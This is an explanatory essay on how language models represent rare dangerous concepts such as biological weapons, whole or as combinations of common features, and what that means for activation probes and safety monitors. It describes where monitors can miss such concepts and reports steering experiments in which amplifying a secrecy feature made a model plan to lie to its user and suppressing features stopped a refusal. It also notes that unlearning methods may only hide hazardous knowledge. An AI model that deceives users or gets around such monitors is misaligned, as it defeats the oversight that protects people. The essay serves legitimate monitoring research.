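# Are rare dangerous concepts in language models represented whole or built from common parts?

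## What does it mean for a concept to have its own direction, or to be a combination?

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. The companies that run these models want to detect when someone uses one for serious harm, such as making a biological weapon, and one way is to examine the network's internal activity while it runs. What they can find there depends on how the network represents the idea. It may have a separate internal signal for making biological weapons, or it may only have signals for much more common things, such as pathogens, production and concealment, with nothing further that marks the dangerous combination. Interpretability, the field that studies the insides of neural networks, has fairly exact terms for this distinction, though several of these terms are less settled than they sound.

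### Activations, directions and features

At every layer, a model computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. If the list had three numbers, we could plot it as a point in a room. Real activations have thousands, but the same geometry applies. A direction is a line through this space, and an activation's position along it measures the strength of some concept. For example, if activations for French sentences are always shifted in the same direction from those for English sentences, a new activation's position along that direction measures how French the text is.

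A feature is a property of the input that the model represents and uses, and researchers usually assume that it has a direction. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write the assumption as a sum:

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ

Here h is the activation, each w is the direction of one feature, and each f is the strength of that feature on the current input. For a French sentence about a dog, the "French" and "dog" terms are large and nearly all the others are zero. Usage of "feature" varies. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) use "feature" for any single number in a layer's output and "concept" for the property of the text. The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* says the literature seems to offer no good definition.

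A space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions. A model can store more features than that if their directions overlap a little, which is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, meaning that reading one feature also picks up some of the others. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, two features that share a single number. The network adds 1 when the text is French and subtracts 1 when it mentions a dog. A reader that interprets positive values as French and negative values as dogs is wrong only when both are present, because they cancel to zero. If each occurs independently in 1% of texts, that happens in one text in 10,000. A network that used the number only for French would miss a dog in one text in 100. Sharing the number therefore reduces errors when the features are rare, provided the reader can treat positive and negative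 values differently. A purely linear reader, which can only scale and shift the number, recovers at most half the variance of either feature, however rare they are.

Researchers can estimate the directions in a trained model with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites activations as sums of a few of its entries. Training penalises the gap between the activation and the rewritten version, and also the total strength of the entries in use, which pushes most of them to zero. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1, 4 and 34 million entries. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active on a token. One entry in the largest dictionary responded to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the SAE had been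 trained only on text. The sums left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained, and dictionaries often have no entry for a rare concept.

Researchers dispute whether models need this kind of unpacking. Superposition became popular as an explanation for why some neurons, the individual units of a layer, respond to several unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from October 2026, Cammarata argues that the field misread its best-known examples. From a preliminary audit of the open model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activity separately. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, replied that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely. Other work supports Cammarata on narrower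 points. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a model's computation about as sparsely as SAE entries do. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This leaves the question open for rare concepts, because a network in which every neuron has one clear job may still have no neuron for making biological weapons.

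### Probes and monitors

An SAE produces a dictionary first, and the researcher then works out what the entries mean. With a probe, the researcher starts by picking a concept, collects texts with and without it, and trains a small classifier to tell the two apart using the model's activations. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold, so its weights define a direction. Peng and colleagues describe an evaluation with 113 such tasks, one of which was to tell whether a name belongs to a basketball player. A good score shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a six-level scale, and a successful probe sits near the bottom. The upper levels require changing the feature and measuring what happens to the model's behaviour.

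A monitor is any system that checks a model in use and raises an alarm. It can be a probe on activations, a second language model that reads the conversation, or a list of forbidden words. Some methods work better than others. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) picked individual neurons to detect harmful text. These generally did better than keyword and similarity search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

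Recall is the share of dangerous cases that a monitor flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. The harmless cases that cause the most trouble are near misses, which contain some or all of a dangerous concept's components (the more common features that form parts of it) but not the concept itself. For example, a newspaper story might describe a vaccine maker that grows a virus in bulk and guards its methods from competitors. The story contains pathogen, production and concealment, but it is a near miss because nobody in it is building a weapon.

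### Coloured shapes

*Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) explains the difference between whole concepts and combinations with toy codes that Thorpe devised in 1989 for neuroscience. Four colours and four shapes make sixteen coloured shapes. One code has sixteen units, one for each coloured shape, such as a red circle or a red square. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in a book chapter also titled *Distributed Representations*, called this kind of code a local representation, with one computing element for each entity. The compositional code has eight units, one for each colour and one for each shape, and represents a red circle by switching on "red" and "circle" together.

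A probe for "red" trained on the sixteen-unit code works perfectly. It puts a weight of 1 on the four units for red things and 0 on the other twelve, so its total is 1 whenever a red shape is in view. Yet no unit in that code stands for red by itself, and Olah sees no reason to say that the code has a "red" feature. The probe detects red by adding up units that each stand for a pair of colour and shape. So a successful probe does not show whether the model itself represents a concept as a single feature.

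The trick also works in reverse, as long as only one object is in view. On the eight-unit code, a probe for "red circle" can add up the "red" and "circle" units and fire when both are on. But if a red square is next to a blue circle, both units are on, so the probe fires even though there is no red circle. The sixteen-unit code avoids this error because its units for "red square" and "blue circle" record which colour goes with which shape. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) studies this kind of confusion in models that handle images and text. It hypothesises that a model in which one neuron fires for both "red" and "square" may mistake a red circle for a green square.

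Some selections cannot be made by any linear probe on the compositional code. Olah's example is a unit that should fire for black circles and white triangles, but not for black triangles or white circles. Call the weights on the four units b (black), w (white), c (circle) and t (triangle), and the threshold θ. To fire for black circles and white triangles, the unit needs b + c > θ and w + t > θ, so the four weights must sum to more than 2θ. To stay off for black triangles and white circles, it needs b + t < θ and w + c < θ, so the same weights must sum to less than 2θ. No choice of weights can satisfy both conditions. On the sixteen-unit code, the unit can make this selection with a weight of 1 on "black circle", 1 on "white triangle" and 0 on every other unit.

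The sixteen-unit code uses more units than it needs. Four on/off units have sixteen patterns, enough for a dense code to give each coloured shape its own. Olah calls this maximal superposition. However, a linear probe can no longer pick out most colours or shapes from the dense code, and two objects at once would produce a pattern already assigned to something else.

Composition and superposition therefore draw on the same limited capacity. A pattern used for "red and square together" can't also stand for something unrelated. With m on/off units, there are 2ᵐ possible patterns. If n features can occur in any combination, they need 2ⁿ patterns, so n cannot exceed m. If the features never occur together, each needs only one pattern, so there is room for 2ᵐ of them, though reading them back takes a nonlinear step. For example, four units can represent four features that combine freely or sixteen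 that never occur together.

Language lies between these extremes, since any one passage uses few of a model's features and most combinations never occur. Olah argues that these unused combinations leave gaps where a network can store more features. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes a model with far fewer active features than neurons, far fewer neurons than features, and far fewer features than patterns of active features. Thorpe's last code is a small example, in which units A and B together mean green, and units D and E together mean square. Colours share units with other colours, and shapes with other shapes, but any colour can still combine with any shape.

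Features with overlapping directions interfere when they occur together, which is a problem for dangerous concepts represented as combinations, because a combination consists of features occurring together. Shi and colleagues give an extreme example with three features in two dimensions, their directions 120 degrees apart. Each feature can be read perfectly when it occurs alone, but all three at equal strength cancel to exactly zero, which makes that input impossible to distinguish from a blank one. A real layer has thousands of dimensions and can keep important directions nearly perpendicular, so we shouldn't expect the features for pathogens, production and concealment to cancel out. But a model can represent a concept as a combination only if the parts stay readable when they occur together.

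(A warning about words. Some authors use "superposition" for what Olah calls composition. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) defines it as representations of concepts that add up to a joint meaning, and *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* describes purple as a superposition of red and blue. Here the word always means more features than dimensions.)

### Three accounts of a rare dangerous concept

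In the weapon example, the component directions are w₁ for pathogens, w₂ for production, and w₃ for concealment. When the model reads a text about secretly making a biological weapon, its activation contains f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ under every account. The accounts differ on what else the activation contains.

If the dangerous concept has a dedicated direction, the activation includes a further term, f₄w₄, whose strength is high when the concept is present and low on near misses. The direction w₄ represents the rare concept itself and is not just the sum w₁ + w₂ + w₃. It corresponds to the red-circle unit. The components can be active at the same time, but they don't account for everything in the activation.

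On the composite account that term is missing, and the model represents the rare concept only by having its components active together. Nanda has described why this could be a problem for detecting danger from single neurons. In his joking example, reported in Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. An inspector could understand both neurons completely and still not know what they mean as a pair. There is suggestive evidence that models represent some specific things this way. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, and that these neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact. But they studied ordinary facts, not dangerous ones, and a fact about an entity differs from a concept, so the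 parallel is limited.

Under a strict composite account, if the vaccine story and the weapons plan switch on the same three components at the same strengths, those components can't distinguish them. The difference has to come from further components, such as those for casualties or targets, or from a record of what goes with what, which the eight-unit code lacks.

On the layered account, a concept can be both a combination and a direction of its own, because its components are active in early layers and later layers combine them into a direction for the whole. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced a similar pattern in Claude 3.5 Haiku, another Anthropic model. They replaced parts of the network with a more readable approximation and followed which features drove which others. When a user asked directly how to make a bomb, features for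 bombs and weapons combined with the word "make" to activate features for making a bomb. Those activated features for dangerous weapon requests, which in turn fed features for harmful requests and refusals. The model also refused to write an advertisement for using two common household cleaners together, a mixture that gives off a toxic gas, though it would advertise either one alone. Peng and colleagues list a feature from the same work for the dangers of mixing those two cleaners.

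This is the best worked example of parts turning into a whole, but it has two limits as evidence about rare dangerous concepts. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try, that the published cases are the successes, and that the readable approximation is not the model itself. The more important limit is that bombs are not rare. News, fiction and history are full of people making them, so a model has many chances to learn "making a bomb" as a unit. The example doesn't show whether a model would do the same for something it has hardly ever read about.

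The answer may also differ between models. Cammarata trained versions of an image network across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small versions had a single neuron for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had neurons for specific cars. If language models behave similarly, a concept that a small model represents as a combination could have its own direction in a large one.

### What "rare" can mean

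A concept can be rare in the text a model was trained on. This is the sense of rarity that matters for what the model learns and what an SAE recovers from it. Templeton and colleagues report a systematic relationship between how often a concept occurs and how large an SAE's dictionary must be before it contains a feature for that concept.

A concept can also be rare in use. Many history books and novels discuss nuclear weapons, but hardly anyone who talks to a chatbot is trying to build one. Rarity in use doesn't change how the model represents the concept, but it increases the share of a monitor's alarms that are false. Suppose a service handles 100,000 harmless conversations and ten dangerous ones, and its monitor flags 80% of the dangerous ones and 1% of the harmless ones. It raises 1,008 alarms, of which eight are real, and someone has to review the other 1,000.

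Finally, a concept can be rare among the examples from which a monitor learned. Developers have some control over this because they can write or generate more examples. Peng and colleagues describe an evaluation that used synthetic texts for each of 500 concepts. The 113-task evaluation tested probes with scarce data and with imbalanced proportions of positive and negative examples. A classifier built on SAE entries did not outperform one built directly on the model's activations in either setting, so an SAE does not automatically make up for a lack of examples. However, generated examples may teach a monitor how the generator writes about a danger, which may differ from how real users write about it.

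A concept is often rare in some of these ways but not others. A famous old method of attack may be common in training text and in the monitor's examples but almost never appear in real use. A new method is rare in all three ways when it first appears.

### Topic, knowledge, capability and intent

"Detecting biological weapons" can mean detecting at least four different things: topic, knowledge, capability or intent. A topic monitor checks whether the text is about biological weapons, so it would flag an arms-control treaty, a thriller or a museum guide on the subject. Knowledge is whether the model has the relevant facts. Capability is whether it can use them to complete a real task that takes many steps and in which things go wrong. Many people who could pass a written exam on the subject would fail at such a task. Intent refers to the user's purpose.

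Judging a model's knowledge from its behaviour is difficult because a model can fail a test and still contain the answers. Shone and Dunlap examined "unlearning" methods, which aim to delete hazardous knowledge from a model, and found that most of the ones they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

Intent is even harder to detect. A vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker can type the same question, word for word, and the model then computes the same activations for both. Only the rest of the conversation, or other information about the user, can distinguish them. Lindsey and colleagues found two families of features that help in part. One responds to particular dangerous subjects, mostly in ordinary documents. These features feed into a second family, which responds to many kinds of harmful requests, typically in a dialogue between a user and an assistant. Dictionaries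 trained only on ordinary text contained very few refusal features. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that a model learns the many kinds of harm in pretraining, and that later training connects them into a general representation of harmful requests. A harmful-request feature is better evidence about a request than a subject feature, but it still classifies only the text, so it may not distinguish a novelist's question from a poisoner's.

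Templeton and colleagues found features for dangerous content, such as the production of biological weapons, but warned against inferring much from the mere existence of such features. They pointed out that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. Similarly, a feature that fires on talk of weapons shows that the text is about weapons, but does not by itself show what the model could do or what the user wants.

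## When would training give a rare concept its own direction?

Training adjusts a model's weights to lower its loss, a number that is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. In pretraining, the long first stage, those tokens come from an enormous collection of web pages, books and other text. A direction for the concept of making biological weapons will form and last only if it helps the model's predictions on that text more than it hurts them. Most combinations of features can't meet that condition, but some clearly do.

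### Why most combinations have no direction

A model with 10,000 common features has about 50 million possible pairs of features and about 167 billion triples. The triples include "pathogens, production and concealment" as well as "pathogens, opera and tax law". The largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million entries, too few to give even each pair its own entry.

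The number of features active at once limits a layer more than the number of directions that fit in it. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that the number of nearly perpendicular directions in a space grows exponentially with its dimensions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) proved that if a layer holds m features, at most k of them active at a time, and a linear probe must be able to read each one, the layer needs a width of roughly k² log m. Going from 10,000 features to the 167 billion possible triples of them only raises log m from 9 to 26. But if 300 common features are active on a token, so are all the triples among them, about 4.5 million, which raises k² from 90,000 to 20 trillion. Giving every triple a direction would therefore cause overwhelming interference, while giving directions to a few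 well-chosen triples would add very little.

A model also needs weights to compute a combination from its parts. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) showed that for a broad class of problems, including logical operations on pairs, computing m features takes at least on the order of m log m parameters. For 167 billion separately chosen combinations, that is about 4 trillion parameters, before any constant factor. Representing the features without computing them can take as few as log m neurons.

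A network can avoid choosing between pairs of features by computing all of them. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024), each neuron takes input from a random subset of the features and fires when at least two of them are active. To read off one pair, you average the neurons whose subsets contain both members. The number of neurons grows roughly as m to the power 2/3, where m is the number of features. For 10,000 features, that is about 460 if we ignore logarithmic factors. But those factors can be large. One of the later bounds that Shi and colleagues list grows with the eighth power of a logarithm, which at 10,000 features comes to about 50 million, as many neurons as there are pairs. So these results describe how the number of neurons grows for very large networks, and we shouldn't read them as estimates for a real one.

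But the loophole matters for anyone who trains probes. In such a network, a probe could detect "pathogens and concealment" exactly as well as "pathogens and opera", because the random neurons make both combinations readable whether or not the model uses either.

It can also help to keep the parts even when a word for the whole is available. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) imagine someone with a very small vocabulary who looks out of the window every day at a tree beside a sidewalk. The word "sidewalktree" would save space, but describing a tree on its own would then take "sidewalktree" plus a second word meaning "no sidewalk". They prove more generally that if the situations are varied enough, a smaller vocabulary that still describes all of them exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many words. Pathogens, production and concealment mostly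 appear in separate texts, about hospitals, factories and tax fraud, which is a strong reason for a model to keep them as separate features.

A model could still learn a direction for the whole concept in addition to those for its parts. Similarly, English has the word "arson" as well as "fire", "building" and "deliberate", because people need to talk about arrests, insurance and motives, which none of those three words brings to mind alone.

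### When a combination earns a direction

A model doesn't need a separate direction for "red bicycle". People write about red bicycles roughly what they write about red things plus what they write about bicycles, so a model can predict the text well enough by adding the two features together. Elhage and colleagues make a similar distinction when they call "cat" and "car" features but "cat+car" a mixture.

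Bleach and ammonia are different. They are the two household cleaners in the advertisement that Claude 3.5 Haiku refused to write, because their mixture gives off a toxic gas. Let b be 1 when a text is about cleaning with bleach and 0 otherwise, and let a do the same for ammonia. To predict the text that follows, the model needs a "toxic gas" score that is 0 for either product alone and 1 for both. A linear score has the form ub + va. It can be 0 for bleach alone only if u is 0, and 0 for ammonia alone only if v is 0, but then it is also 0 for the mixture. A single neuron solves the problem if it adds b and a, subtracts 1, and passes on the result only when it is positive. That neuron writes its output along some direction in the activation, and this is a dedicated direction in the sense used here. (The real case is messier, since bleach alone also comes with warnings.)

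Lindsey and colleagues found such a signal behind that refusal. The model activated features for bleach and for ammonia, and a separate cluster of features for the dangers of mixing them. That cluster activated features for harmful requests, which in turn activated features for refusing. The refusal features led the model to begin its reply with "I", as in "I apologize".

The researchers then suppressed parts of this chain. When they suppressed the danger cluster, the model wrote the advertisement, though it eventually added a warning because the suppression did not cover the words "bleach" and "ammonia" in its own reply. When they suppressed the harmful-request features instead, the model no longer refused immediately, but it wrote something closer to a public safety announcement than an advertisement.

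This is good evidence for a dedicated representation. The researchers left the features for bleach and ammonia in place, but those features weren't enough to make the model refuse. Information about the danger also remained in the model without the harmful-request features, so the two are at least partly separate. But the researchers assembled the "cluster" of features by hand, and it also covers related household products such as vinegar. The model may have learned the dangers of mixing cleaners as a family, which is easier than learning one pair because the family comes up more often than any single pair.

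The same paper has a medical example in which the prompt never names the concept. The prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache, pain in the upper abdomen and abnormal liver tests, and asked which other symptom to check for. These symptoms activated features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, and some of those features respond most strongly to the word "preeclampsia" itself. The model suggested asking about visual disturbances, a sign of the condition. Suppressing the preeclampsia features made it suggest asking about decreased appetite instead, which fits a different diagnosis. So a list of common parts can activate a dedicated feature for the whole concept if the model has already learned that concept. Medical texts give models plenty of chances to learn preeclampsia.

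### Frequency, savings and interference

We can write the trade-off as

net benefit = p × s − c

where p is how often the concept occurs, s is the loss that a dedicated direction saves each time, compared with using the parts alone, and c is the cost of the interference it causes. The direction pays for itself when p is greater than c/s.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a direction reduces loss by 2 units each time its concept comes up, and that its interference adds 1,000 units per billion passages of training text. For a household danger that appears in 10,000 of those passages, the direction reduces loss by 20,000 units, twenty times what the interference adds. For an obscure method of attack that appears in 10 passages, the reduction is only 20 units, so total loss is lower if the model leaves the method as a combination. The break-even point is 500 passages. The obscure method could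 still get its own direction if that reduced loss by more than 100 units each time, for example because the passages about it are long and full of words that the parts predict badly.

The tradeoff between a feature's value and the interference it causes was central to *Toy Models of Superposition*. In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. The features differed in importance, meaning how heavily the loss counted errors on them. When the features were active nearly all the time, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

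A network can represent more features when all of them are rare, because they seldom interfere with each other. But it gains less from representing a feature that is rarer than the rest. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the usual compromise, in which frequent or important features get cleaner directions and rare ones are crowded together. A rare dangerous concept could therefore have a noisy direction of its own.

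In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) worked out the balance for much larger toy networks, with 10,000 equally important features. Narrow networks kept some features and dropped others almost completely, even when all were equally frequent. Above a critical width, the networks kept every feature. That width grows as E log(n/E), where n is the number of features and E is the average number active at once. With 50 active, the formula gives about 265 multiplied by an unspecified constant. When features differed in frequency, the networks tended to keep the most frequent first and the rarest last, and the frequent ones got more room and less noise.

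Their mathematics suggests that my kind of fixed cost c, convenient for an illustration, is too pessimistic about rare features.

In their formula, the error from dropping a feature is proportional to p, and the noise from keeping it is proportional to p × log(1/p), so both shrink as the feature gets rarer. Making a feature a thousand times rarer, from 1 passage in 100,000 to 1 in 100 million, raises the logarithm only from 11.5 to 18.4. If the same formula applies to a single rare feature in a language model, a wide enough model should develop directions for very rare concepts.

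That condition may not hold. Guo and colleagues do not model the effects of limited training data, and they give their networks every feature directly as an input. A language model has to learn from limited examples that the combination of pathogens, production and concealment is worth computing. With only ten examples, it may never learn this, however much room it has.

### Frequency in real models

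The most detailed measurements come from Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*. They started with 25 factual relations, such as the one between a country and its capital, covering 10,488 different subjects and objects. They dropped one relation from the analysis because 74% of its answers were "Antarctica". They studied OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, two open models with public training data, and GPT-J, an older open model with 6 billion parameters. For each relation, they counted how often the subjects and their objects occurred together in the training data. For the OLMo models, they searched about 2 trillion tokens, divided into the same sequences the models trained on. They also tested eight saved copies from different points in training.

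They measured linearity by testing whether one simple map could replace the model's own computation. If the model reads "Miles Davis plays the" and answers "trumpet", s is its activation for "Miles Davis" in a middle layer and o is the final activation from which it produces "trumpet". The map is o ≈ Ws + b, where the matrix W and the vector b are computed from eight examples and must then work for every other musician. The researchers used the map to calculate how to edit s so that the model would answer "guitar" instead, then made the edit and checked whether the answer changed. They call the share of successful edits "causality" and treat a relation as nearly perfectly linear when its causality exceeds 0.9.

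Causality correlated more strongly with how often subjects and objects occurred together (0.82) than with the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the object alone (0.59). Relations consistently became nearly linear once their pairs had occurred together about 1,000 times on average in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B. It didn't matter whether a model reached that count early or late in training. In 2 trillion tokens, 1,000 occurrences is only one per 2 billion tokens.

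There are good reasons not to apply these thresholds to dangerous concepts. Merullo and colleagues measured a map that serves a whole relation, with many subjects and objects, whereas a dangerous concept is a single thing with no list of pairs to average over. Even for facts, the link between frequency and linearity was weaker for single pairs. From their measures of linearity, they could predict how often an object occurred to within a factor of ten about 70% of the time, but their predictions of how often a subject and object occurred together were barely better than guessing the average. If the thresholds did apply, biological weapons as a subject would almost certainly clear them, because of decades of news and history, but an obscure method might not.

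Counting is also harder. On eight commonsense relations, the correlation fell to 0.42, perhaps because two words occurring together is a poor sign that a text expresses the relation. A text can explain what historians do without using the phrase "researching history". For a dangerous combination, counting shared mentions can also overestimate how often the concept occurs. Texts that mention both pathogens and production are mostly about making vaccines or inspecting food, so the two words can occur together thousands of times even when the dangerous concept hardly occurs.

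Failing to reach the threshold also doesn't show that a model uses a composite representation. Given five examples, OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, although causality for that relation was only 44% and a star and its constellation occurred together 21 times on average. The model had the knowledge in some form the linear map did not capture, and we don't know whether that form was a sum of common parts.

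Merullo and colleagues claim only a correlation, because testing for causation would require retraining models on altered data. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports the link between co-occurrence and linearity, but it also shows that results can depend on which concept researchers probe for. In a model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes for black and white stones were right only 62–75% of the time, while probes for "my stone" and "your stone" reached 99%. A model could likewise have a clean direction for a danger that differs slightly from the category its developers had in mind.

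In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied the training data to study the concept of toxic language. They first trained a tiny network to fit 12 features into four dimensions, and measured how closely each feature's direction lined up with its nearest neighbour. As they added more examples of the under-represented features, the overlap dropped sharply towards the average for the others. They then trained versions of OLMo-1B on a fixed amount of clean web text, adding text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, in proportions from 0% to 25%. Probes for toxicity were, on average, only about one percentage point more accurate on the model with 25% than on the one with none. The gain was clearest among the attention heads (parts of a layer that move information between tokens) that were already best at detecting toxicity.

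So more exposure can make a harm-related direction cleaner. But toxic language is a broad, common property, and the probes also worked on the model trained without the added text. The experiment is better evidence about how clean a direction is than about whether a rare concept has one. The effect of removing dangerous texts is a separate question.

*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) examined when models learn to apply criteria such as "active voice" from the name alone. Across 1,270 measures, when a model learned a criterion did not correlate with how often its name occurred in the training data, and models learned some criteria with very common names late. The paper tested behaviour, not directions, so it doesn't contradict Merullo and colleagues. But it gives a reason to doubt that counting a weapon's name in a corpus is a good way to measure a model's exposure to the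 concept.

### What safety training changes

After pretraining, developers train a model further on dialogues, including harmful requests that it should refuse. This can make a rare concept common in the training data. To use invented numbers again, suppose a danger is mentioned 500 times in 2 trillion tokens of pretraining text, and developers then write 500 requests about it for a set of 100,000 training dialogues. The danger has gone from one mention per 4 billion tokens to one dialogue in 200.

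The formula still applies, so higher frequency is not enough unless a dedicated direction also lowers loss compared with using the parts. In safety training, it may lower loss only slightly. If the right response to every harmful request is much the same apology, the model gains little by distinguishing a biological weapon from a bomb. It only has to recognise that the request is harmful, and one general direction that uses existing danger features can mostly do that.

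The available evidence mostly fits this. Lindsey and colleagues found a general harmful-request feature fed by features for particular subjects, including assassination, criminals and blackmail. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread later described another general feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which responds when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. *Refusal mechanisms* reported early experiments in which researchers made the open model Llama 2 7B Chat treat a request for a pie recipe as harmful while still identifying it as a request about pie. That would be hard to explain if the model did not represent harmfulness separately from each particular task.

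Still, "one general direction" is probably too simple. Lindsey and colleagues ran 200 varied harmful prompts through their method and found several dozen features that consistently influenced refusals, which fell loosely into several groups by meaning. Safety training could have produced some finer distinctions among kinds of harm. But the evidence comes from the finished model, so we can't tell which features existed before safety training and which resulted from it.

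The formula suggests that safety training would create a direction for a specific danger when the training examples include harmless requests that closely resemble dangerous ones. If the model must refuse to help with a secret weapons plan but help the secretive vaccine maker, the three components the two requests share no longer predict whether it should refuse. The model then needs either a dedicated direction for the weapon or one more common component, such as an intention to hurt people.

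## What do feature dictionaries show about rare and dangerous concepts?

To find out whether a model has formed a direction for a rare concept, researchers can train a sparse autoencoder on its activations and search the resulting dictionary. In the best-known search of this kind, Templeton and colleagues found an entry for biological weapons in a dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, but no entries for many ordinary places that the model knew well.

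### How rare a concept can a dictionary reach?

The researchers' largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million entries, but only about 12 million of them fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. To test its coverage, the researchers looked up families of names. They gave the model a short phrase for each name, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five entries that fired most strongly on the last token. Claude then described what each entry responds to, and a person judged whether any description singled out the name. Only about 60% of the London boroughs had an entry, although Claude 3 Sonnet could list them all and name tens of streets in many of them.

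The researchers repeated the exercise with chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, using 100 to 200 names in each category. In all three dictionaries, a name was more likely than not to have an entry once its frequency reached a threshold slightly below one divided by the number of entries in use. For the largest dictionary, that threshold is roughly once in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a dictionary would need about a billion entries in use to be likely to include a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. An obscure method of attack is probably too rare to have an entry in the existing dictionaries.

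Templeton and colleagues counted an entry as dead if it didn't fire in a sample of 10 million tokens. An entry that fires on average once in 100 million tokens would have about a 90% chance of being counted as dead. Most of the roughly 22 million dead entries are probably failures of training, but a few could in principle represent very rare concepts.

Rarity has a similar effect in images. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes SAEs for a collection of bird photographs in which very few birds have purple underparts. The SAE learned no separate entry for purple underparts, and none of the four images that best matched the concept showed them.

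Templeton and colleagues warn that a concept without its own dictionary entry may still be present in the activations. If a dictionary has entries for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state", together they pick out New York City. The missing boroughs could be represented the same way, with "district of London" firing alongside a few entries for what is particular to each place. Or each borough could have a dedicated direction that the SAE failed to find. The 60% figure is consistent with both explanations, so it doesn't show whether the missing boroughs are built from common parts or represented whole.

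The same activations can make a concept look like a single feature or a combination, depending on the type of SAE. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports how well SAE entries picked out 15 categories of photographs and Yelp reviews. With an SAE that lets any number of entries fire, 13 of the 15 categories were easiest to detect by requiring several entries to fire together. But for 12 of the 15, the best result overall came from a single entry in a different type of SAE, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest entries.

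### The biological-weapons entry

The 34-million-entry dictionary contained an entry that Templeton and colleagues labelled "Developing biological weapons". The passages that activated it most strongly are mostly warnings that discuss why terrorists might choose biological agents or how these compare with other weapons. None of the published fragments reads like instructions. The paper's appendix labels the same entry "Discussion of the threat of biological weapons", which fits the examples better.

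The appendix also lists at least six closely related entries in the same dictionary. One is for terrorist groups that use biological or chemical weapons, another is for accidental release or deliberate misuse of dangerous agents, and two have nearly identical labels about modifying viruses to make them more dangerous. This resembles the pattern for the concept of San Francisco, which had one entry in the smallest dictionary, two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Researchers call this feature splitting. A monitor that tracks only the main entry could therefore miss a text that activates one of the others instead.

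Some of the common parts also have entries. The smallest dictionary has one for secrecy or discreetness. When the researchers held it at five times its highest normal strength, the model planned in its scratchpad to lie to the user and keep a secret. So Claude 3 Sonnet appears to have directions for at least one component of the dangerous concept and for the general subject of biological weapons. This doesn't show that it has a direction for the combination of pathogens, production and concealment in a particular plan.

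The evidence suggests that the weapons entry tracks a topic rather than a capability. To show a capability, researchers would have to change the entry and test what the model could then do. They did something similar with an entry for scam emails and found that turning it up could make the model write one, which it would normally refuse to do. Their section on dangerous content reports no such test for the weapons entry. Even if turning up that entry made the model talk about weapons, this would only show control over the subject of its output, because a fluent answer about a weapon can still be wrong.

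We also don't know how reliably the entry detects its concept. The researchers asked Claude 3 Opus to rate about 1,000 activations for each of four other entries, including the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. Strong activations nearly always fitted the label, while weak ones included some for related things, such as other San Francisco landmarks. But the researchers had chosen these entries because their meanings were straightforward. They also had more trouble measuring recall, the share of relevant cases in which an entry fires, and an entry that is almost always right when it fires could still miss most of the cases that matter.

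Work on unlearning gives more evidence that entries for dangerous subjects track topics. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) finds entries related to biological weapons by discarding every entry that fires on more than about 1% of ordinary Wikipedia text, then ranking the rest by how often they fire on hazardous documents. The researchers achieved some unlearning with a single biology entry. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) instead searched a public catalogue for entries relevant to biosecurity. The selected entries fired on words like "bacteria", "cellular" and "infection", which appear in any microbiology textbook.

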